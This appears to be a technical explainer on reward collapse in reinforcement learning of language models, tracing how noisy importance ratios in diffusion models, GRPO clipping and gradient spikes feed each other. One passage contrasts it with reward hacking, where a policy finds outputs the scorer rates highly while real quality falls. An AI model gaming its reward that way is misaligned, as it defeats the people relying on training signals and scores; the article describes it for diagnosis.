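# Reward collapse in reinforcement learning of language models: how gradient spikes and policy drift feed each other

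## How reinforcement learning updates a language model, and what reward collapse is

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a set of prompts, a program or a second model grades the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers do this late in a model's development, after it has learned to write from ordinary text, and use it heavily for mathematics and programming. Sometimes the average grade climbs for hundreds of steps, then drops abruptly and does not recover, a failure called reward collapse. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace one kind of collapse to a feedback loop inside the training algorithm. The loop involves a quantity called the importance ratio,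 which exists only because trainers use each batch of answers more than once.

### One training cycle

The model in training is the policy. The word means a probability distribution: given a prompt, the policy assigns some probability to every possible response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. Take the policy as it stands and sample several responses to each prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the version of the model that produced it is the behavior policy.
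2. Score every rollout. For a mathematics problem the scorer can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0. For open-ended requests it is usually a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Convert the scores into advantages. The advantage of a rollout is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline for its prompt.
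4. Take a gradient step that makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. Often the trainer takes several such steps on the same batch, and each one is an inner update.
5. Throw the rollouts away and sample new ones from the updated policy.

To compute the gradient in step 4, the software finds the direction in weight space that would raise each rollout's log-probability, multiplies it by that rollout's advantage, and averages the results over the batch. A negative advantage reverses the direction.

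Subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient on average, but it makes it much less noisy. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an extra network that predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out that the extra network is typically as large as the policy itself, so the saving is considerable. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares them with each other. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

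Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model generates a group of four rollouts for the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and one ends in the right answer, 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right answers, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when it is the only one in the group. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

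### Reusing rollouts, and the ratio that corrects for it

Sampling takes time and hardware, so trainers like to make more than one inner update per batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice, and Zhong and colleagues used two in their main set-up. The first update poses no problem because the policy and the behavior policy are still the same model. That update changes the policy, so by the second, the batch comes from a model that differs from the one being trained.

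Suppose the behavior policy gave a certain answer 10 percent of the time and the current policy would give it 20 percent of the time. In the old batch that answer turns up half as often as it should, so each copy of it ought to count double. The correcting factor is the importance ratio:

ρ = (probability of the rollout under the current policy) / (probability of the rollout under the behavior policy)

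Weighting each rollout by the ratio ρ makes the gradient from the old batch correct on average. This ratio is exactly 1 at the first inner update and moves away from 1 as the policy changes.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated steps on the same data with no correction often produce destructively large updates. Multiplying by ρ does not cure this, since nothing stops the optimizer from driving the ratio of a good rollout higher and higher. Their remedy was to clip it. For each sample PPO maximizes

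min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is a small number, often 0.2. The minimum always picks the more pessimistic of the two terms. Once a ratio has moved far enough in the direction that the advantage favors, the clipped term takes over. That term is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the rollout stops contributing.

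Here is the group of four again, after one inner update, with invented but plausible ratios and ε = 0.2.

| Answer | Advantage | Ratio ρ | ρ × advantage | Clipped ρ × advantage | Effect on the next inner update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (right) | +1.73 | 1.3 | +2.25 | +2.08 | none: already up by more than 20% |
| 398 | −0.58 | 0.7 | −0.40 | −0.46 | none: already down by more than 20% |
| 418 | −0.58 | 0.9 | −0.52 | −0.52 | lowers its probability further |
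| 468 | −0.58 | 1.1 | −0.64 | −0.64 | lowers its probability |

The wrong answer in the last row became more likely because the model produces every response with the same weights. An update that makes one piece of working more likely also does so for similar responses.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was −0.39 with the unclipped ratio and 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. The negative average comes from one task, a running robot, on which the unclipped version ended up far worse than random. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a language model, though the failure is recognizably the same.

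GRPO keeps the clipped objective and averages it over the group. It usually adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. According to Lambert, many trainers of reasoning models now omit that penalty. Versions of GRPO also define the ratio differently. *DeepSeekMath* gives each token (a word or word fragment that the model handles as one unit) its own ratio, while the formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the version that Zhong and colleagues analyze use one ratio for the whole response.

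Their version also differs from PPO by multiplying the gradient directly by the clipped ratio. A rollout with a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε therefore still contributes to the update, with its weight capped at 1 + ε, whereas differentiating PPO's objective would give zero. This difference hardly affects their argument, because both versions leave a large ratio uncapped when the advantage is negative.

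### Two kinds of language model

All of this assumes that the software can compute the probability of a rollout. Whether it can depends on how the model writes.

The term "language model" usually refers to an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36. If an update raises the first to 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the response probability becomes 0.432. The importance ratio, which is the new probability divided by the old one, is then 1.2. It can be computed exactly from the token probabilities.

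A diffusion language model starts from a row of masked positions and fills them in over several passes, in any order, using context on both sides of each gap. Much of its appeal is that it can fill several positions in one pass. LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the diffusion model Zhong and colleagues used in most of their experiments, produced 256-token rollouts in 128 passes.

Because a diffusion model can produce the same response by filling in its tokens in many different orders, no single product gives the probability of the finished text. The exact probability has to account for every order, and n tokens have n! of them. Ten tokens have about 3.6 million orders, and 256 tokens have more than 10 to the power of 506. That is too many to compute, so trainers use an estimate based on a few random maskings, usually of a lower bound on the log-probability called the ELBO. The importance ratio of a diffusion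 model is therefore a ratio of two estimates, but GRPO's formula treats it as exact.

### What a collapse looks like

People who run this kind of training watch a handful of curves, and a collapse tends to show on several of them.

Reward collapse is a steep fall in the reward curve that does not recover. When Zhong and colleagues trained all the weights of a diffusion model with GRPO, the average reward fell abruptly at around 300 steps. *Ring-lite* (Ling Team, Inclusion AI, 2025) reports the same problem in autoregressive models, with rewards that dropped steeply, failed to return even to their starting level and ended in complete collapse. This happened both in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and in an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model. Neither group specifies how deep or how long the fall must be. Deciding that a run will not recover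 is partly a judgment, since teams often stop a failing run to save the hardware. One of the collapsed runs in the diffusion paper had its importance ratio fixed at 1, so noise in the ratio cannot have caused that collapse.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, a rough measure of how strongly a batch pushes on the weights. Zhong and colleagues count a step as a spike when its norm is more than 30 percent above the average of the previous 50 steps. Healthy runs occasionally exceed this low threshold, so the important signs are how often spikes occur and whether that rate is rising. In their GRPO run, the spike rate accelerated and the moving average rose with it, so later spikes had to be larger in absolute terms to count. *Ring-lite* also reports that gradient norms rose, with occasional spikes, before the reward collapsed.

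Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability across possible next tokens. It is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when the model is almost certain of each one. The Ling Team ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a model that had been trained for different lengths of time to imitate worked solutions. Versions with more imitation training had lower entropy and collapsed earlier, and this pattern held for both of the team's architectures. Lower entropy may not have caused the earlier collapse, however, because more imitation training also changes much else about a model.

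Response length is the least consistent of the four. In the *Ring-lite* runs, it swung widely from step to step, so each update averaged over a different number of tokens, and the team links those swings to the gradient spikes. In other training, length moves in one direction. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards based on signals such as the model's own confidence. In one run, responses grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the limit, while entropy approached zero and accuracy fell from a peak of 16.6 percent to 13.9 percent. With a KL penalty, responses became too short instead, and final accuracy did not improve. A sudden change in length is therefore a warning sign, but its direction does not identify the fault.

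### Failures with similar names

Reward hacking and reward collapse have nearly opposite effects on the reward curve. In reward hacking, the policy finds outputs that the scorer rates highly but a person would not, so the reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was a success. In reward collapse, the training reward falls, so people can notice the failure without a separate test.

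In entropy collapse, the policy concentrates its probability on a few responses, or on one. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) calls this distribution collapse and attributes it to the objective. Expected reward is highest when all probability is on the single best response, and the objective has no term that rewards diversity. A policy can therefore lose nearly all its entropy while its reward stays high. The thesis distinguishes this from reward hacking and from badly specified rewards, though it acknowledges that hacking makes it worse. The *Ring-lite* results suggest that low entropy can also come before a reward collapse, so the same run may have both.

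The phrase "reward collapse" has an older and unrelated meaning. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song et al., 2023) uses it for a defect in reward models, the networks that score responses. A reward model trained for long enough on human rankings of responses ends up giving every prompt the same distribution of rewards, because the ranking objective carries too little information about the prompt. The distribution should depend on the kind of request. Short stories about a friend should get a continuous range of scores, while answers to a question about a capital city should score either high or low. This defect can occur when no policy is being trained, and it does not involve a falling reward curve.

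A more recent use of the term falls between the earlier ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward collapse" to mean a joint fall in response length and accuracy in models trained with a reward that favors brevity. A run counts as collapsed if, on a standard set of mathematics problems, average reasoning length falls below 500 tokens and accuracy stays at least 5 percent below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. In one run, accuracy fell from 88.8 percent before training to 65.8 percent after 1,200 steps, and average length fell from 5,553 tokens to 901. This looks much like the other collapses on a chart, but the push toward short answers comes from the reward formula.

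### The loop in outline

Zhong and colleagues explain reward collapse in diffusion models as a feedback loop. Random error in the estimated importance ratio makes some rollouts count far more than they should. When such a rollout dominates an update, it causes a gradient spike, which moves the policy abruptly away from the behavior policy. This policy drift multiplies the noise in the importance ratios of later updates, which increases the ratios' variance and makes another spike more likely.

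## How estimation noise enters the importance ratio

Trainers compute a diffusion model's importance ratio by estimating two log-probabilities, subtracting one from the other and exponentiating the difference. An error that looks small in the log-probabilities can therefore make the ratio wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Estimating a probability from random maskings

The exact probability of a response is an average over all the orders in which the model could fill in its tokens. If the token probabilities of a two-token response multiply to 0.20 in one order and 0.05 in the other, the response has a probability of 0.125. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead averages the logarithms of these products, which here gives the logarithm of 0.10. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO cannot be greater than the true log-probability.

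The advantage of the ELBO is that a program can estimate it without working through a complete order. For a response x,

ELBO(x) = E[ (1/t) · Σ log π(xᵢ | the masked text) ]

The sum runs over the masked positions. E is the average over t, a random number between 0 and 1, and over maskings that hide each token with probability t. For a single draw, the software picks t, hides tokens accordingly, runs the model once, adds up the model's log-probabilities for the hidden tokens, and divides by t to make up for the tokens that stayed visible. A variant with less random error picks the number of hidden tokens, l, directly and multiplies the sum by n/l, where n is the response length. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant.

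Estimates from single draws can differ greatly. Suppose a response has four tokens, and one draw hides only the third. Given the other three, the model assigns the hidden token a probability of 0.9. The estimate is 4 × log 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66 for the whole response. Another draw hides all four tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. This estimate corresponds to a probability of 0.006. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 109, even though the model and the response are the same.

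Averaging many draws would reduce the error, but each draw requires a pass through the model. Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* that LLaDA's developers needed up to 128 draws for a reliable estimate, and that a later preference-training method worked with eight. Reinforcement learning has to repeat the estimate for every rollout, so it usually uses five or fewer draws. Ou and colleagues used two, as did Zhong and colleagues for LLaDA.

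### From a noisy logarithm to a noisy ratio

Write η for the random error in an estimated ELBO. The estimated importance ratio is then

ρ̂ = exp(ELBO_current + η_current − ELBO_behavior − η_behavior) = exp(ΔELBO) · exp(Δη)

Here ΔELBO is the real change in the ELBO between the two policies, and Δη is the difference between the two errors. Zhong and colleagues call the first factor policy drift and the second noise. (The drift factor is itself only an approximation of the true ratio, because each ELBO falls short of its log-probability by an unknown amount. That is a bias, and more draws do not remove it.)

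When the noise is symmetric, a Δη of +3 is as likely as a Δη of −3. The first makes the ratio about 20 times too large and the second makes it about 20 times too small. These errors do not cancel, because the average of 20 and 1/20 is about 10 rather than 1. The ratio cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so symmetric noise in its logarithm produces a long right tail in the ratio.

A convenient measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which equals (Σw)² / Σw² for importance weights w. Eight equal weights give 8, but if one weight is far larger than the others, the result is about 1. If the policies have not drifted and Δη is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the ratio is log-normal, with mean exp(s²/2) and mean square exp(2s²). Dividing the square of the mean by the mean square gives exp(−s²), which is the effective sample size as a fraction of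 the actual number of samples.

| Standard deviation of the log-noise | Average ratio (true value 1) | Chance of a ratio above 100 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2 in a million | 37% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 90 | 6.2% | 0.01% |

The percentages in the last column hold for large samples. A group of eight rollouts always has an effective sample size of at least 1, so in practice one rollout tends to dominate the update at s = 3. About 40 percent of such groups would contain a ratio above 100, even though every true ratio is 1.

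Importance weights are supposed to make the gradient from old rollouts correct on average, but they can't do this when the weights themselves average 7 or 90. If s were the same for every rollout, the inflation would act like a higher learning rate. But some responses are harder to estimate than others, and the noisiest estimates inflate the weights most.

Because s is squared in the exponent, a moderate reduction in noise greatly increases the effective sample size. Four times as many independent draws cut s in half, and reducing s from 3 to 1.5 raises the effective sample size from 0.01 percent to about 10 percent.

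Real estimation noise need not be normal, so the table is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. Zhong and colleagues report that the estimated ratio of a single rollout can reach 10⁵, which is certainly large enough to matter, and one of their plots includes values above 10⁶. The natural logarithm of 10⁵ is 11.5, or 0.045 per token over a response of 256 tokens. An error of less than 5 percent in each token's probability is therefore enough to produce that ratio if all the errors are in the same direction. With normal noise and s = 3, about one rollout in 16,000 would have a ratio of at least 10⁵.

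### Using the same masks for both policies

Much of this noise is avoidable. When the trainer estimates the two ELBOs, it can draw fresh random masks for each or use the same masks for both. The choice matters because the variance of a difference depends on how the two errors move together:

Var(Δη) = Var(η_current) + Var(η_behavior) − 2 · Cov(η_current, η_behavior)

With independent masks, the covariance is zero, so the two variances add. With shared masks, a draw that makes the response look likely under one policy also makes it look likely under the other, so most of the error cancels.

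Suppose an update makes every hidden token in the earlier four-token response 1 percent more likely, whichever tokens are masked. If both policies get the same masks, either draw gives the correct ratio of 1.01⁴, or about 1.04. If the current policy gets the draw with one hidden token and the behavior policy gets the draw with four, the ratio comes out at about 114. With the draws swapped, it is 0.0095. Real updates do not affect all tokens equally, so shared masks still leave some noise, but far less than different masks do.

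Shared and independent masks differ most at the first inner update, when the two policies are still identical. With shared masks, both estimates are the same and the ratio is exactly 1, provided the software runs both passes the same way. Estimation noise therefore can't distort the ratio until the policy changes. Independent masks make the ratio random even at this first update. In both cases, the gradient's direction is still noisy because the trainer also computes the gradient from a few random maskings.

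Ou and colleagues use the same masking level and masked positions for both policies. They combine this with coupled sampling, which pairs each mask with a second one that hides exactly the tokens the first leaves visible. A draw that hides few tokens therefore always has a partner that hides nearly all of them, which evens out the kind of disagreement in the four-token example. This pairing also guarantees that every token contributes to the estimate.

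### One pass instead of many draws

Before ELBO-based ratios became common, trainers used an estimate that took less compute. One method that used it was d1, which *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) describes as the first reinforcement-learning method for masked diffusion language models. d1 hides the entire response and a random part of the prompt, then runs the model once to get a probability for each response token. This is a mean-field approximation, meaning that it treats the tokens as independent of each other.

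The tokens in an answer are not independent. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, "New York" and "San Francisco". With both positions masked, the model gives "New" and "San" 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Francisco" 0.5 each in the second. The product for "New York" is 0.25, half the true value, and "New Francisco" also gets 0.25. This estimate takes little compute and avoids the random choice of masking level, but averaging won't correct its error.

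Tang and colleagues plotted importance ratios from the ELBO and from d1 after one policy update on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The ELBO ratios had high variance, while the d1 ratios were biased and could lie far from the ELBO values. These plots are only examples, so they give little evidence of how often either error does harm. Their more general mathematical argument, which leaves out clipping, is that if the two log-probability estimates are off by at most δ and δ′, the error in GRPO's objective can in the worst case be as large as a constant times exp(δ + δ′).

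Their own method, wd1, drops the ratio. It weights the log-probability of each rollout by a function of its advantage, so an error in the estimate affects the objective only in proportion to its size. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, wd1 scored 51.2 percent with 256-token responses, against 25.8 percent for their reproduction of d1. Both methods used the same one-pass estimate, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio because wd1 also weights good and bad rollouts differently. Removing the ratio does not guarantee stability either. When Ou and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with wd1 at its default settings, the run collapsed immediately.

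### Where the noise in the ELBO comes from

An ELBO estimate involves two random choices, the masking level t and the particular tokens to hide at that level. Rojas and colleagues separated their effects with the law of total variance. If Z is the result of one draw,

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | t)] + Var(E[Z | t])

The first term is the noise from choosing which tokens to hide at a given masking level, and the second is the noise from choosing the level. In measurements on 1,000 texts, most of the variance came from choosing the level. This is consistent with the four-token example, where the two draws disagreed mainly because one hid a single token and the other hid all four. The noise from choosing tokens was greatest near t = 0, where few tokens are hidden and the factor 1/t is large, and fell to zero at t = 1, where only one masking is possible.

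They also found that the average loss rises smoothly with t, along a convex curve. The ELBO is the area under this curve with its sign reversed. Their algorithm, Group Diffusion Policy Optimization (GDPO), therefore estimates it by numerical quadrature, which takes a weighted sum of the curve's values at a few fixed points instead of picking t at random. Standard two-point Gaussian quadrature, for instance, would use t ≈ 0.21 and t ≈ 0.79 with equal weights. GDPO draws one random masking at each point.

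Rojas and colleagues tested the estimator by repeating each estimate 16 times on 1,000 texts and comparing the results with a reference value from 1,024 random draws. Quadrature had lower error and variance than random levels, and two or three points were enough for most of the gain. Their theory is less convincing. With N points and K maskings at each, the variance falls as 1/(NK) under general conditions, the same rate as for ordinary random draws. The faster rate of 1/(N²K) requires the variance of the model's log-probabilities to shrink as N grows, but the model's probabilities do not depend on N, which is a setting of the estimator.

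All of these measurements concern the ELBO, not the ratio. When a trainer shares masks between the policies, much of the noise from the masking level cancels, so the ratio could improve considerably less than the ELBO. More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Rojas and colleagues trained four models on Countdown, changing only the ELBO estimator. The more accurate estimators led to higher test accuracy, and three-point quadrature beat random draws even when the random draws used more passes through the model. The experiment does not separate the estimator's effect on the ratio from its effect on the gradient.

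### Dividing the logarithm by the length

Ou and colleagues took a different route with ELBO-based Sequence-level Policy Optimization (ESPO). They first tried the raw ratio for the whole response and found it practically unusable. The difference between two ELBOs typically grows in proportion to the length of the response, and exponentiating it gave either astronomically large or vanishingly small ratios. ESPO therefore divides by the number of tokens, n, before exponentiating:

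ρ = exp( (ELBO_current − ELBO_behavior) / n )

For a 256-token response, taking the geometric mean of the token ratios turns a raw ratio of 10⁵ into 1.046. This suppresses noise effectively, but it shrinks real changes by just as much. A response that has truly become twice as likely gets a ratio of 1.0027. Nearly all the weights are close to 1, so the effective sample size is high, but the weights no longer correct for old rollouts.

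The team compared four versions on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. Two used the mean-field estimate and two used the ELBO. In each pair, one computed a ratio for every token and the other a single length-normalized ratio for the response.

| Estimate | Ratio for each token | One ratio for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | failed to learn effectively | failed to learn effectively |
| ELBO | improved, then became unstable and collapsed | learned quickly and reached the highest reward |

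Ou and colleagues attribute the collapse of the token-level version to the fact that one token's share of the ELBO is not a probability. Noise could also explain the collapse. If a draw hides one token out of 256, the formula multiplies that token's log-probability by 256, so a 1 percent increase in its probability produces a ratio of about 13 before any averaging over draws. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the ELBO's success depended on how the ratio used it.

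The KL penalty can introduce the same exponential. GRPO's usual estimate of the penalty contains the ratio between the policy and the reference model, so it also amplifies ELBO noise. On Sudoku, training with this estimate stagnated at a low reward, while training with half the squared difference of the ELBOs, which has no exponential, was steady. The penalty can't account for ESPO's lead over d1, however. With 256-token responses, using the squared version in d1 changed its Sudoku accuracy from 24.1 to 23.1 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for ESPO.

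More draws also helped Sudoku training, which converged much faster with two or four draws than with one, but Countdown gained little. Going from one draw to four lengthened training on a coding task by 61 percent, from 5.61 to 9.06 hours for 100 steps. The increase is far less than fourfold because generating rollouts takes up much of the time.

It is unclear whether ESPO solves the problem. Ou and colleagues found it stable when they trained all of a model's weights on coding tasks for 2,000 steps. But the GRPO run in which Zhong and colleagues counted gradient spikes also used ESPO and trained all the weights, on GSM8K, and it ended in reward collapse.

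The very large ratios in the second paper are harder to interpret because they come from ESPO runs. A length-normalized ratio of 10⁶ would mean that the hidden tokens had become, on average, a million times more likely, which masking noise could hardly cause in a working model. Zhong and colleagues do not specify whether they plotted raw or normalized ratios, or whether the runs behind the plot shared masks. The plot probably either shows raw ratios or includes steps after the policy had broken down. In both cases, it is evidence that extreme ratios occur, but only weak evidence of how much of their size is noise.

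### Estimating fewer tokens

*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes another option, spatio-temporal pruning, which reduces the randomness in the response. Before generation starts, the method fixes a small share of the tokens by copying them from an answer the model produced earlier. It also skips the last few denoising passes and fills in all remaining tokens at once. The fixed tokens need no estimate, so the ELBO covers a shorter sequence.

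Liu and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the ELBO estimate, but not by how much. In their experiments, the method fixed 5 percent of the tokens. If the variance grows with the square of the length, that removes about 10 percent of it. At s = 2, the effective sample size would rise from 1.8 to 2.7 percent, but the ratio would still have a heavy tail. They report relative accuracy gains of up to 81.7 percent on logic tasks. Gains that large may come more from starting with parts of earlier answers than from a less noisy ratio.

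A second theorem bounds the bias and variance of GRPO's loss in terms of the variance of the ELBO difference. It assumes that the estimated difference never exceeds some constant K. The justification is that clipping and the KL penalty keep the two policies close, but they do not reduce the random error from masking. The bound's constants depend on K, and a ratio of 10⁵ would already require K to be above 11.5, so the result is most informative when extreme ratios are absent.

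### Comparing the algorithms in one framework

Each of these methods comes with its own code, settings and evaluation, so the published scores are hard to compare. *DARE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs several algorithms in one training framework on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. One of them, SPG, uses no importance ratio and treats reused rollouts as if they were new. It uses the ELBO for good rollouts and an upper bound for bad ones. Coupled-GRPO uses the complementary masks described above. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on the harder problems of MATH.

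| Algorithm | LLaDA, GSM8K | LLaDA, MATH | Dream, GSM8K | Dream, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76.5 | 34.6 | 77.2 | 39.6 |
| d1 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 41.0 | 80.3 | 40.4 |
| SPG | 83.5 | 40.6 | 59.4 | 25.2 |

Noise in the ratio was probably not the main cause of these results, because SPG should then have been the safest choice. SPG did well on LLaDA but left Dream far worse than before training. d1's crude one-pass estimate improved both models, and on Dream it beat Coupled-GRPO's two-draw estimate.

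These results are correlational. The algorithms differ in their likelihood estimates, masks and loss functions, so the table doesn't show whether any one of these differences caused a success or failure. It also gives only final accuracy, and a low final score could follow a sudden collapse or a slow decline.

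## How a noisy ratio produces a gradient spike

The importance ratio determines a rollout's weight in the gradient. GRPO clips the ratio to keep this weight near 1, but the clip sets no upper limit for rollouts with negative advantage. If noise makes the ratio of such a rollout far too large, that rollout can outweigh the rest of the batch.

### The four cases of clipping

GRPO takes its objective, min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), from PPO. For a positive advantage, the smaller of the two products is the one with the smaller ratio. For a negative advantage, it is the one with the larger ratio, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. The objective therefore gives each advantage an effective multiplier, m:

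m = min(ρ, 1 + ε) if the advantage is positive

m = max(ρ, 1 − ε) if the advantage is negative

Zhong and colleagues use m directly as a rollout's weight in the gradient and divide the total by the group size. Differentiating PPO's objective instead removes a rollout wherever the clip is active, as *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) shows. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are:

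| Advantage | Ratio | Multiplier in the version of Zhong and colleagues | Multiplier from differentiating PPO's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Positive | below 0.8 | ρ | ρ |
| Negative | below 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Negative | above 1.2 | ρ, with no upper limit | ρ, with no upper limit |

When ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, the multiplier is always ρ. Descriptions of PPO don't always distinguish between the two columns. For example, *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) describes the objective as enlarging small updates when the advantage is negative, which matches the 0.8 in the table but not the 0.

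Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, divide the cases in the same way for autoregressive models. They point out that a good rollout with a low ratio is not clipped but can do little harm, because its multiplier is below 1. Only a bad rollout with a high ratio can have an arbitrarily large multiplier. They also explain that a tighter clip inside the minimum would not help, because the minimum always picks the unclipped product when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. A cap has to replace the minimum or be applied outside it, as in dual-clip PPO.

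### Why the negative case has no cap

Schulman and colleagues designed the objective to be pessimistic. It ignores a change in the ratio that would improve the objective and includes one that would worsen it. When a bad response becomes more likely, the objective gets worse, so it uses the full ratio.

Leaving out the clip here is sensible when the ratio is exact. Suppose an update aimed at other responses has made a wrong answer 1.5 times as likely. With the clip, this answer's gradient would be zero and would not help undo the mistake. Without it, the gradient has a weight of 1.5, and the correction gets stronger the more the answer's probability has risen. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argues that the minimum in PPO's objective is important for optimization for a similar reason, in addition to giving a lower bound. *Policy Optimization With Penalized Point Probability Distance*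 (2018) reports that PPO performed dramatically worse without the pessimistic term in preliminary experiments.

Exact ratios are rarely very large. They are never negative and average 1 over rollouts from the behavior policy, so at most 1 in 1,000 can reach 1,000. This limit does not apply to estimated ratios. If the noise in the log-ratio is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, about 1.1 percent of estimated ratios exceed 1,000 even when every true ratio is 1, which is more than ten times the maximum for exact ratios.

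Noise can also produce a high ratio when there is no mistake to correct. Suppose a wrong answer has already become less likely, with a true ratio of 0.7, so PPO would leave it alone. An error of +5 in the log-ratio multiplies the ratio by 148, and the trainer then pushes the answer's probability down with a weight of 104. An error of −5 can make PPO skip a correction that it should have made. If a wrong answer has become 1.5 times as likely, the error reduces its estimated ratio to 0.01, and PPO leaves it alone. The skipped correction would have had a weight of only 1.5, so missing it changes the update far less than making the needless one.

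The errors also affect good and bad rollouts unequally. If the log-noise has a standard deviation of 2 and every true ratio is 1, the average multiplier in Zhong and colleagues' version is 0.76 for good rollouts and 7.6 for bad ones. On average, training therefore pushes the policy away from bad responses ten times as hard as it pushes toward good ones. Most of that difference comes from a few rollouts with very high ratios.

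Liu and Chen describe a related problem that does not require noisy ratios. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so correct steps in a failed solution get a negative advantage along with the mistakes. If one of these correct tokens has a high ratio, the update that lowers its probability can be large, because the ratio is not capped when the advantage is negative. PPO also lacks this cap, but it estimates a separate advantage for each token, which should make the problem less common.

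They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small autoregressive model, with objectives that differed only in their clipping, and tested it on three sets of competition mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 17.5 percent with GRPO and 20.7 percent with a version that limits the ratio in all four cases. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 53.3 percent before training to 49.7 percent with GRPO, but rose to 55.3 percent with the fully clipped version. In their ablations, the most important gap in GRPO's clipping was the case where the ratio is high and the advantage is negative. These results measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about gradient spikes.

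### One outlier among eight rollouts

For example, eight rollouts for one prompt might include four right answers and four wrong ones. The right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. We assume the gradient of each log-probability has length 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Seven rollouts have a ratio of 1, and noise gives the eighth a ratio of 1,000.

The length of the update also depends on the directions of the eight contributions. If they all point the same way, the total length is the sum of their lengths, and if they are at right angles to each other, it is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The table gives both results, using the multipliers from Zhong and colleagues and ε = 0.2.

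| Eighth rollout | Multiplier | Length of update, same direction | Length of update, right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Ratio 1,000, positive advantage | 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Ratio 1,000, negative advantage | 1,000 | 125.9 | 125.0 |

When the advantage is positive, the error has little effect because the clip reduces the ratio from 1,000 to 1.2, making the update only about 2 to 3 percent longer. Differentiating PPO's objective would remove the rollout from the update and make the update slightly shorter, with a length of 0.88 or 0.33.

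With a negative advantage, the update is between 126 and 354 times its normal length. The outlier has 99.3 percent of the total weight, and the effective sample size drops from 8 to 1.01. Almost all of the update goes toward making one wrong answer less likely, and the other seven rollouts barely affect its direction. A limit on the gradient norm, which trainers commonly use, would shorten this update without changing its direction.

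A batch normally contains more than one group, which reduces the outlier's effect. Ou and colleagues used a batch size of 96 for GSM8K. If one rollout in such a batch had a ratio of 1,000, the other 95 had a ratio of 1, and all the gradients were the same length, the update would still be 11 to 102 times as long as normal.

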